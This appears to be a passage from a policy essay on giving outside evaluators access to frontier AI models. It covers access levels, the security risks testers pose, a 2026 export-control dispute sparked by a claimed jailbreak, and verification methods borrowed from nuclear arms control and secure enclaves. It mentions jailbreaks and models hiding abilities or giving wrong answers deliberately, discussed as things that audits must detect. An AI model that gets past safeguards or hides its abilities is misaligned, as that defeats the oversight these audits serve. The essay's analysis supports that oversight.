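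Part of the disagreement is about labels. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning at level 2. Much of the case against black-box audits is therefore a case for level 2 access, which carries fewer risks than giving access to the model's internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, but only as the minimum for an informative audit, and leaves open when auditors need more.

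Even white-box access to a model reveals only part of what can go wrong. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of unreleased models. They define four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They don't consider the top two levels feasible yet, so voters shouldn't expect outside testers to catch a developer determined to fool them.

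### What testers could leak

Hurel and colleagues produced their study for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, some from frontier laboratories. Google supported the project. The resulting matrix sets seven security risks against seven types of access, with a further column for misuse of the model to cause real-world harm.

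A rating is high if the access would be the main means of attack, medium if it would make an attack meaningfully easier, and low if it would contribute only indirectly. Three of the types show how much the risks differ:

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model, including by distillation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
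| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Getting round its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure of secrets | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after it should have ended | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative and expect to revise. Most of the real incidents they cite didn't involve evaluators. One that did was the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA, but Meta had sent researchers the weights. Structured access avoids doing that. Google supported the study and has an obvious interest in how much access outsiders get, but the study argues for making access workable rather than restricting it.

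The study also leaves out testing by government regulators. This is a significant gap for shared decisions because the study names state-sponsored groups as likely attackers for every deliberate risk it lists. A developer may well see a foreign government's institute as both a tester and a possible thief, and so consider the study's ratings too low.

The proposed safeguards go by risk, so the right ones for each type of access are those that address its worst ratings.

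- For querying, the main worry is that testers will find ways round the safeguards and that these will spread. Hurel and colleagues propose a fixed period for such attacks and an agreement on how to disclose the successful ones. Against distillation, they suggest limiting queries, reviewing the logs for suspicious patterns and banning testers from collecting answers to train another model.
- For reading internals, they propose secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer, and working environments from which testers cannot export anything. Developers and evaluators would also screen staff, agree when to destroy data and report any exposure.
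- For changing internals, they propose fine-tuning in an isolated environment, vetting the testers and setting logins to expire automatically. Testers would have to tell the developer about any dangerous ability within an agreed number of hours.

Their list of safeguards has no entry for tampering, even though changing internals gets a high rating for it. The isolated environment would probably remove most of the danger if testers worked on a separate copy that the developer deleted afterwards, because their changes would never reach a customer.

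Hurel and colleagues use the three access levels from Charnock and colleagues but define them differently. The original level 1 includes the model's raw reasoning and the developer's standing instructions, while the RUSI version includes them only at level 2. A government negotiating for "level 1 access" should therefore ensure that the agreement lists exactly what that includes.

### A biology test at each level

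Suppose Barbados and its neighbours fund a small testing institute. Before a vote on a new American model, they ask the institute whether the model gives dangerous help with biology that people can't get from existing tools.

At level 1, the institute's biologists ask the version without refusal training a few hundred questions about planning laboratory work and fixing mistakes. They compare the answers with those from models that anyone can download. Then they put the same questions to the version that customers will use. If the first version gives expert help that the downloadable models don't, the institute knows the model is capable of it, and the second set of results shows how much of that help the safeguards block. If the first version does badly, the institute knows only that its own questions didn't draw out such help.

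The institute could leak quite a lot even at Level 1, the lowest level, so that level is not safe to give to several dozen delegations. Some of the model's answers may be hazardous knowledge, and so may any prompts that get past the safeguards. A thief who stole the login could also use a frontier model that refuses almost nothing.

At level 2, the institute fine-tunes the model on a few correct answers and tests it again. A large jump in its score suggests that the model had an ability it wasn't showing, although it may have learned from the examples. Word probabilities also help the institute compare models that answer wrongly. A model that gave the right answer a 40% chance is much closer to being useful to an attacker than one that gave it 1%. This level adds the risk that the institute's training data could leak and show others how to bring out the same ability. A specialist could also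 use the probabilities to work out parts of the model's design.

At Level 3, the institute can read the developer's own biology tests in full and check whether the developer removed the material it said it had removed from the training data. The institute can also examine the model's internal workings for signs that the model identifies a correct answer internally but outputs a wrong one. This access would give the institute trade secrets, the developer's most hazardous transcripts, and perhaps enough internal data to reconstruct part of the model.

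None of this shows whether a beginner would succeed in a real laboratory with the model's help. Finding out requires a trial with people, which Hurel and colleagues list as a separate kind of evaluation. Participants would only need to chat with the model, so the most direct evidence about danger may require shallow access and a lot of time.

### Choosing the lowest level that answers the question

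Charnock and colleagues suggest level 1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, level 2 for significant jumps in ability, and level 3 when a model is a large step forward and the decision to deploy it depends on the results. By that rule, every shared vote on a much stronger model would call for level 3, which would show outsiders the most sensitive material whether or not they needed it.

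Voters would do better to start from the claim their vote depends on. If the institute finds at level 1 that the model gives dangerous help and the safeguards don't stop it, a government that would vote no on those grounds needs no further evidence. If its vote depends on the claim that the model cannot give such help, the institute should go on to level 2, because a poor score on questions alone is weak evidence for that claim. Level 3 is for claims the institute can't test from the model's answers, such as claims about what the developer left out of the training data.

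The institute doesn't have to take a whole level of access at once, either. To check a claim about training data, it needs documents, which it could read in a supervised room without access to the model. To check for a hidden ability, it needs to fine-tune the model but could do without the developer's internal reports. But documents can't replace testing, and deep access is of little use to a team with only a week to use it.

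The access the institute needs also depends on the kind of release. If customers will only query the model through the developer's interface, level 1 covers most of what they could do with it, and the remaining doubt is mainly about abilities nobody has yet managed to draw out. If the vote is on publishing the weights, the institute should ask for fine-tuning access from the start, since anyone who downloads the model will be able to fine-tune it.

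## Keeping access from being withdrawn: the 2026 dispute over Mythos

In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to shut foreigners out of its two newest models, and within hours users worldwide, including outside testers, lost access to both. The controls lasted 18 days. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited until September for access that Anthropic had offered it around the start of June.

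### From a limited release to a shutdown

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had judged too risky for general release. The model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) suggests that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this work, but for the time being the company chose the members itself.

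On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it would always exclude the electricity company in a country the size of Barbados.

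The EU had lobbied for access for weeks. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the EU still had to set up security safeguards first, and that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access.

Anthropic then released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to approved partners.

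Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter imposes an export licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign national use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

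### Who kept access and who lost it

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models.

| Group | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 1 July |
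|---|---|---|---|
| Public users of Fable 5, American or foreign | No access | No access | Access |
| Approved US organisations using Mythos 5 | No access | Access, including for foreign staff | Access |
| Mythos partners outside the US | No access to Mythos 5 | No access to Mythos 5 | Waiting while Anthropic and the US government discussed adding them |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Neither model | Mythos 5 only | Both models |
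| ENISA | An offer, but no working access | The same | The same, until September |

Some early testers never lost access to the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two of them, the network company Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems. They probably kept access because Commerce had named only the two newer models, not because it had judged these firms more trustworthy than the others.

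Constantin also describes ENISA as cut off, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the EU lost access within days of getting it. But given what ENISA's official said in early June, the agency more likely lost the prospect of access than access it already had.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. According to Sacks, a company that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. He also said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls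 as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes almost all of this. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every model would stop nearly all new releases.

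It is hard to tell from the public record who was right. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, which supports its case, but it had an interest in the result. It also added new filters before Fable 5 came back, so there was something to improve. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking ability, and it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible motive, a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody in government had raised this with it.

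Allied governments were badly placed to assess the disputed jailbreak. The British institute had worked on Fable's safeguards and could have examined the jailbreak, but the order shut out foreign testers along with everyone else. Even after 26 June, when American organisations were using Mythos 5 again, foreign evaluators could not examine it. For a country that has to judge a model, this is worse than a complete shutdown, because the model is in use and only one government can check it.

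The order was also poorly suited to the stated danger. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so if Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, banning only foreigners would have left much of the risk in place. Commerce probably framed it that way because export law let it restrict transfers to foreigners but gave it no general power over unsafe products.

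Even that power was doubtful. Commerce had said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to change this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable never sees its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that foreigners might copy a model's abilities by distillation. But the export rules on releases to foreigners inside the US don't cover compiled software, even though people can reverse-engineer it with enough effort. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later.

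### Allied reactions and the "trusted partners" idea

Leaders of the G7 countries met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued in remarks quoted by The National (2026) that both sides gain if Europeans can safely use the best models, because European and American financial systems are interconnected.

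The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts also objected, signing an open letter that asked the government to lift the restrictions. Defenders had lost a tool for finding flaws, while Chinese models that could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 could remained available to anyone.

Leaders at the summit discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban, diplomats told Reuters (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Some had raised the idea with Lutnick at the opening dinner. One source said the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post. The choice matters for shared decisions because a scheme for countries could have given each member's testing institute a permanent place, whereas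 one for companies might have admitted a few large banks and left their governments without access.

The leaders did not settle it. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that their joint statement promised closer coordination and asked officials to study the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs. Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in his letter nine days later, but the organisations he approved were all American. He lifted the ban on 30 June, so the allies no longer needed an exemption.

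By the autumn, Anthropic's own route was the one outsiders could actually use. On 6 October the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three access tiers, which security teams apply for, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. The latest version, Mythos 5.2, is still restricted to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asks of all such arrangements who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. It also notes that "trusted partner" is a political label that doesn't specify a level of access.

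### ENISA's long wait

On 10 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This was 101 days after Bloomberg reported the offer, and the export controls account for only 18 of those days. For much of the rest, the two sides were negotiating how much access ENISA would have and what kind, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

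ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra faster than to Mythos, within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. This suggests that waiting for Anthropic's consent delayed ENISA longer than the US government did, though the two are hard to separate because Anthropic was still working out with the government which foreign partners to admit after the ban ended.

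ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. According to one insider, the British institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 either. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration of the model ENISA was testing, so ENISA's findings may not apply to the versions that other organisations use.

### What would have made access firmer

ENISA needed permission from both Anthropic and the US government, and in June it could not compel either to give it. The EU's legal powers over models became enforceable only on 2 August, and the Commission has not said whether those powers sped up the agreement. Several remedies sound promising, and the events of June are a fair test of each.

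The US could promise its allies in a treaty that it would not cut off their testing institutes. But such treaties usually include an exception for national security, which was the reason Commerce gave. A treaty would still have entitled allies to an explanation and a meeting. The German Marshall Fund more modestly proposes a transatlantic working group to resolve disputes about AI export controls. It notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea hold important parts of the chip supply chain, so the US has reason to listen to them. Barbados has no comparable leverage and would do best to join an agreement that larger states had negotiated.

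A 30-day notice period would have lasted longer than the ban. It would also have left the public using a model that, if Sacks was right, could help build cyber weapons. Notice should probably go to vetted testers but not to the public. Organisations approved for Mythos 5 already had access to its hacking abilities with fewer restrictions, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 was no reason to cut them off. Lutnick partly conceded this in his letter of 26 June. If a foreign employee of an American company could safely use Mythos 5, nationality alone was not the danger.

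**Agreed grounds for suspension.** Hoefer distinguishes two tests a government could apply. The first is whether a model adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere, and the second is whether it has a dangerous ability at all. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 would have passed the first test but, like nearly every other frontier model, failed the second. The first test is harder to apply because officials need to know what every rival model can do, but it is the better basis for an agreement. Allies could check the host state's claim against models they can download, and the host state would have to explain why it had singled out one company.

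CAISI already evaluates frontier models for the American government, but the government has published no rule about which findings lead to which restrictions. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could become part of such a rule. RUSI worries that the White House and the laboratories will settle the terms between themselves. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for the government to see certain models before release. The threshold for which models count is classified, so other countries cannot hold the US to it.

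**A neutral testing site.** ENISA and the Commission's research centre are building a secure platform for testing AI, due by the end of 2026. If the model stays on Anthropic's computers, however, any such site is only a place to log in from, and it would have been cut off on 12 June like all the others. A site that holds the weights is much harder to switch off, but the weights have then spread to another country, and the US would have a stronger legal claim to forbid that than to forbid remote use. A secure room at the developer's offices would have failed too, because the order covered foreigners inside the US. A trusted site could still have helped ENISA get access in the first place, because ENISA had to show Anthropic that it could handle the model securely. With a site ready in May, it might have started months earlier.

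None of these remedies would require a developer to keep its testers up to date. ENISA had access only to a named version, which was already out of date when that access began. It would have needed a contract that promised access, within a fixed number of days, to the most capable model Anthropic offers to anyone. A developer could also promise to go to court if a government ordered it to cut off foreign testers, as Microsoft has promised for its European cloud services. A court would probably not reach a final judgment in 18 days, but a government that expects a lawsuit may write a narrower order.

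States with a vote on deployment could also ask for a rule that permission to deploy lapses if their testers lose access. Under that rule, the US could not have restored Mythos 5 to American organisations on 26 June while allied institutes still had no access. Either the institutes would have regained access, or American power companies would have gone without a tool for finding flaws in their systems. Washington would be reluctant to agree to such a rule, and some allies might not want to force that choice either.

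### The case for a fast off switch

Some people would draw the opposite lesson, that the government was right to act quickly and should have a better power to do so. Hoefer takes this argument seriously. A capability that has spread cannot be called back, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. Even Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived.

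The shutdown also worked, in that both models were off within hours, but this was possible only because the weights had stayed with Anthropic. Sharing decisions about AI without spreading the technology depends on someone being able to turn the model off, and at present only the developer and its host state can do that. A country that had voted against releasing Fable 5 would presumably have welcomed the order.

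The June case is weak evidence, though, that governments need to act before they are certain. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm, and the government lifted the controls in under three weeks. The case does show how much harm a broad order does when the evidence is uncertain. Hospitals and banks lose a defensive tool, allied evaluators can't check the claim, and foreign governments start looking for suppliers that Washington can't cut off.

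A narrower power would let the host state suspend the public version at once, on its own authority, if it believed the safeguards had failed. The suspension would end after two weeks unless the government had shown its evidence to an agreed group of evaluators, some of them foreign. These evaluators would keep their access during the suspension so that they could test the claim. On 12 June, this power would have taken Fable 5 away from the public just as quickly, while letting the British institute examine the jailbreak and ENISA continue negotiating.

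It would fail if the leak came through the evaluators. If a hostile group really had got into Mythos through an approved organisation, the US would need to close that organisation's account without warning, and might be unable to explain why without exposing an intelligence source. The other governments would then need a way to confirm that the reason was genuine without seeing the intelligence.

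## Confirming facts without revealing secrets

Suppose a nuclear-armed state promises to take a warhead apart and invites a state without nuclear weapons to check. The inspectors need to confirm that the object is a warhead and that nobody diverts the plutonium, but they must not learn how the warhead works. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the first state may not help others build nuclear weapons and the second may not accept such help, so showing the inspectors the design would put both states in breach.

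A foreign institute that wants to test an AI model has a milder version of this problem. The developer won't hand over the weights, and the institute may not want to reveal its test questions.

### The UK-Norway exercises

In 2007, Britain became the first country with nuclear weapons to research disarmament inspections with a country that had none, Norway. Their report, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), describes the main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. Norwegian experts played Torland, a nuclear-armed kingdom that was dismantling one of its last ten "Odin" bombs. British experts played inspectors from Luvania, a republic without nuclear weapons. Swapping roles let each country see the other's difficulties and helped keep real weapon secrets out of the exercise. A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

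Torland let the inspectors in under "managed access", an agreed procedure for bringing people without security clearance into a secret site. The inspectors gave up their phones and watches and were escorted everywhere, and Torland covered up equipment along their route. Torland supplied all the instruments, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. At the exit, Torland's staff read through the inspectors' numbered notepads. The inspectors could use their own computers in a room outside the secure area.

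Most of the inspectors' work was keeping track of one object. They swept rooms for radiation, sealed doors and containers, and marked each seal with glitter in glue so that Torland couldn't swap the seal for another. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. Torland also made mistakes. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

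The inspectors reported high confidence that the objects Torland had declared went through the whole dismantlement process. But they could not confirm that the main object was an Odin bomb, and carefully tracking a container is of little use if it held the wrong object at the start. The two governments call this the initialization problem, and the exercise did not try to solve it.

A second exercise, in December 2010, put the countries in their real-life roles at a British nuclear weapons site. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and not to volunteer help. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors*, the hosts refused to release floor plans or say how the weapon's container was built, and allowed four inspectors at a time into the building for at most 75 minutes. Changing into protective clothing used up much of that time,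 because the two sides had different ideas of where "the facility" began. The Norwegians completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results.

The two visits had different purposes, so the comparison is loose. Still, the inspectors with helpful hosts came away much more confident, even though neither group could tell whether the weapon was genuine. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) warns that people who get to know each other may mistake trust in the other side for confidence in the evidence. A ministry that deals with a friendly AI developer could easily make the same mistake.

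### Turning a measurement into a green or red light

An information barrier is a device or procedure that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer. The British and Norwegian version has a detector that picks up gamma rays from a sealed container. A processor compares their energies with those expected from the material the host declared, shows a green or red light, and deletes the data. The inspectors used it four times in 2009 and got a green light each time.

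That version only recognised cobalt. The two countries tried a later one on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. It checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold, because weapons-grade plutonium has a high ratio. The exact ratio may be secret, so inspectors learn only which side of the threshold it falls on.

A lump of the same plutonium would also produce a green light, so the light doesn't show that the container holds a bomb. The two governments concluded in 2010 that a device like this could show at most that an object was consistent with being a nuclear weapon.

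Both sides also have to agree on the question before they measure. Inspectors who could keep changing the threshold would soon find the exact figure, since seven yes-or-no answers can identify any whole number from 1 to 100. AI tests can be less strict because scores are fairly safe to publish. A device could release the score itself and protect only the weights, the test questions and the model's answers.

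Each side has reason to distrust a device built by the other. A host could rig it to show green, and an inspector could make it store the secret reading. Britain and Norway designed theirs together, from ordinary parts that either side could remove and examine. They wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which version was easier to check. Eight years after they started, they still called the device a research tool.

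In the 2010 exercise, the inspectors used a simpler method to check the seals. They picked two sets at random from the host's supply, took one away to pull apart, and had the other put on the container. A host who had tampered with some of the seals couldn't have known which ones the inspectors would examine.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a method in which random choice matters even more. The method adapts zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else, from cryptography to physical objects. The equipment never records the secret, so nobody has to trust a device to hide it.

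In this method, a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead onto a row of detectors. Some parts of the warhead block more neutrons than others, so the pattern of counts is a picture of its interior. To hide this picture, the host privately loads the detectors with the picture's negative beforehand. Each detector is a tube of gel in which neutrons turn tiny droplets into visible bubbles. The bubbles stay, so the counts from the beam are added to the preloaded counts.

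In an example with two detectors, a genuine warhead produces counts of 30 and 70, so the host preloads 70 and 30. After the test, both detectors show 100. The inspector knew in advance that a pass would give this result, so learns only that the item passed. A fake that produces 50 and 50 would bring the totals to 120 and 80.

A cheating host could preload the detectors with 50 and 50 so that the fake passes. To prevent this, the inspector tests the item alongside a reference warhead known to be genuine. The host brings two preloaded sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes with which item.

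| Item | Preload that suits a genuine warhead (70, 30) | Preload that suits the fake (50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead (30, 70) | 100, 100: pass | 80, 120: fail |
| Fake (50, 50) | 120, 80: fail | 100, 100: pass |

The cheat works only if each item is paired with the preload that suits it, which happens half the time. Over five rounds, a cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of going undetected. The random choice can't hurt an honest host, because both preloads are the same.

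In practice, counts vary by chance. A count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10, so readings of 120 and 80 might occasionally come from a genuine warhead. Larger counts vary less in proportion to their size, which makes a real mismatch easier to tell from chance. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) aimed for about 1,200 bubbles per detector, a count that varies by about 3%.

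Their experiment at Princeton used seven detectors, and aluminium and steel cubes stood in for a warhead. When the cubes matched the reference, the counts were flat apart from random noise. The researchers then tested four fakes. Three were unmistakable: a mirror image, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine item would produce a result that uneven about 1.3% of the time. For a difference that small, the researchers recommend repeating the test or using a stricter standard.

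They also worked out the odds when the test is imperfect. Suppose there are *n* items including the reference, and a mismatch goes unnoticed with probability β. A cheating host's chance of escaping detection in one round is at most 1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*). With two items and a β of 0.1, this is 55%, compared with 50% for a perfect test, and the chance of escaping detection in all five of five rounds is about 5%. With ten items and the same β, the chance for a single round is 19%.

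A panel drawn mostly from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examined the 2014 proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, point out that it shows only that items match, so without a genuine reference warhead they could all be empty containers. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a deployed missile that the inspector picks. The panel thought an inspector might suspect the host of planting a fake there, and proposed comparing warheads from several missiles. A host would then have to plant many fakes, so the initialization problem would shrink but not disappear.

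The panel's other main worry was that a failed test reveals secrets. If the neutron source didn't switch on, the detectors in the example would still hold 70 and 30, and the inspector could work out the genuine warhead's 30 and 70. Even a slight misalignment could reveal some information. This risk discourages cheating, but an honest host also faces it whenever the equipment goes wrong. One remedy would be to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, though the panel wasn't sure this would hide enough.

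Marleau and colleagues also noted that a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who chose the challenges, whereas arms control usually has to convince other states as well. Anyone who didn't choose the challenges may suspect that the two sides staged the exchange. A vote on an AI model would raise the same problem, because most delegates would not have been at the test.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

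AI testers also have reason to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that sees them may train a later model on them, even by accident. But *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that many proposals for secure testing protect only the developer.

A secure enclave can protect both sides, because even the computer's owner cannot read what is inside this sealed-off area. A test in an enclave works roughly as follows:

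1. One side starts an enclave on a rented computer. The chip produces a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip could have.
2. The developer and the auditor each check that the fingerprint matches software they trust.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions. Nothing runs until each has approved the other's code.
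4. The test runs, the agreed results come out, and the enclave shuts down.

Anthropic, the British institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) report that the test took under two hours once everything was set up. But the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the biology questions were also public, so neither side risked exposing secrets.

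By November 2026, a pilot had used real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions that no model had ever processed. The benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied the questions, and the nonprofit auditor AVERI encrypted them and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set about harmful content in Singapore. A small state's institute therefore tested a company's private model without holding the weights or handing over its questions, which is close to what Barbados would need.

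Barbados would still have had to trust Google a good deal. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against them. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the enclave's signature. The plan was to let Google hide parts of its code only if they used functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. But Gemini relied on private components that Google found too hard to replace, so nobody outside could check all the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Half of the paper's thirty authors list Google as an employer, although they report these weaknesses plainly.

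The pilot used a model that fits on one graphics chip. Trask and colleagues leave the largest models, which need many chips, to later work. They say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

Beers and Toner argue that secrecy is no longer a conclusive excuse for companies to refuse outside testers. The Gemini pilot supports this for small models, but a company can still refuse without giving a reason, because nothing runs in the enclave until the company agrees. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could compel companies to agree.

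The need for approval also makes an enclave poorly suited to exploratory testing. If the Barbadian institute got a surprising answer in its biology test and wanted to fine-tune the model, it would have to write new code and ask for approval again. It would do better to explore through ordinary access first and use the enclave only for a fixed set of questions that it wants to keep secret.

An enclave might have helped in the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5. The US government could have run its secret jailbreak there on both Fable 5 and a freely downloadable model. Allies would have learned whether Fable 5 gave more dangerous help than the other model, without seeing the jailbreak. The test would not have helped them judge the report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, because that was a claim about people rather than a model.

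### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A developer could put a well-behaved model in the enclave and sell a different one. This is the initialization problem again, but software makes it easier to solve. A short code called a hash identifies the weights and changes if anyone alters them.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses this. The enclave publishes the model's hash and test results. Customers then use the model inside another enclave, which runs only weights that match the hash. The hash would also have to cover the safety filters and standing instructions around the model, or the developer could change those after the test.

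Their prototype ran three standard tests on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model. Producing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip without an enclave. Most of the difference arose because the enclave had no graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with one to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use, while Trask and colleagues cite the chip maker Nvidia's figure of less than 5% extra. Even if Nvidia is right, the developer would have to serve every customer from an enclave for the guarantee to hold.

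All these systems depend on the chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that each government can rely on the chip it trusts. This makes the result more convincing but the secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one of the chips could leak them.

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer returns a score with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. The developer must commit first so that it can't tailor the weights to the questions, just as the warhead's host must load the detectors before the inspector chooses.

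Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations inside a model rather than a complete audit, and frontier models are far larger. The developer also sees the auditor's questions, so the auditor needs new ones each time and should keep hazardous information out of them. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

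### Checking a training run

If states agree to limit training runs, they will need to know what a developer trained and how. One way to check is to repeat a small part of the training. The developer saves copies of the weights during training, along with a record of the data it used. An inspector picks two of the copies, re-runs the training between them and checks that the result matches the later copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, so that the inspector's government never receives the records.

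*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a procedure for checking pieces of a fine-tuning run inside secure hardware, allowing for small numerical differences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that methods for checking full training runs still need research and development.

Re-running a declared training run cannot reveal an undeclared one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a device that records a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The inspector keeps only the hashes, and can later require the developer to send the data behind a random sample of them to a secure facility for checking. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one. A developer could still train a secret model inside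 the building, but would struggle to get it out through the monitored cables.

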